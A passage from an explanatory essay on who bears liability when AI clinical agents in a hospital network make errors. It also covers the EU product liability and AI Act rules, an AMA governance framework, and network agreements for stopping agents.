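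The law also has to divide the cost. Suppose the patient's losses are $1 million and the supplier of hospital B's system is responsible for 40%. If the supplier is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the patient gets $600,000. Under joint and several liability, she can claim the whole amount from any responsible party, which then has to recover the other parties' shares from them. This protects patients better, but it could make a large hospital reluctant to join a network with small suppliers that can't pay.

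The doctor who approved the decision should probably be responsible only for mistakes that a competent doctor would notice in the time available, and her hospital for giving her too little time. Making her responsible for every mistake would be simpler, but she can't see how hospital A's system works, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that she will miss many of its errors however careful she is. It would also give suppliers and hospitals less reason to prevent those errors, although they are better able to do so.

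The European Union has revised its product liability law with some of these problems in mind. The new version treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and courts can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The law does not cover doctors' negligence, which remains a matter for each country.

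### The rules for agents in health care

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, published a framework for clinical agents in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its basic principle, which is that agents that perform clinical functions must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. Four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Vaidya notes that professional groups are writing such guidance because no federal regulation covers these agents. The AMA can't make hospitals or suppliers follow the framework, though hospitals could copy its questions into their contracts.

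The European Union's AI Act is binding and addresses several of the problems above. Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can interrupt them, and must help the people who oversee them stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. But hospitals can't rely on these duties yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which should include most medical devices.

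Even then, the Act will mainly regulate individual systems and the organisations that supply or use them. It requires a way to stop hospital B's system, but doesn't settle whether hospital A may cut that system off from a shared network. The hospitals would have to settle that in the contract they sign when they join. TEFCA, the American network for exchanging health records, works under a common agreement of this kind. A diagnostic network could adopt a similar agreement and add rules for what agents may do, how fast they may do it, and who can stop them at night.
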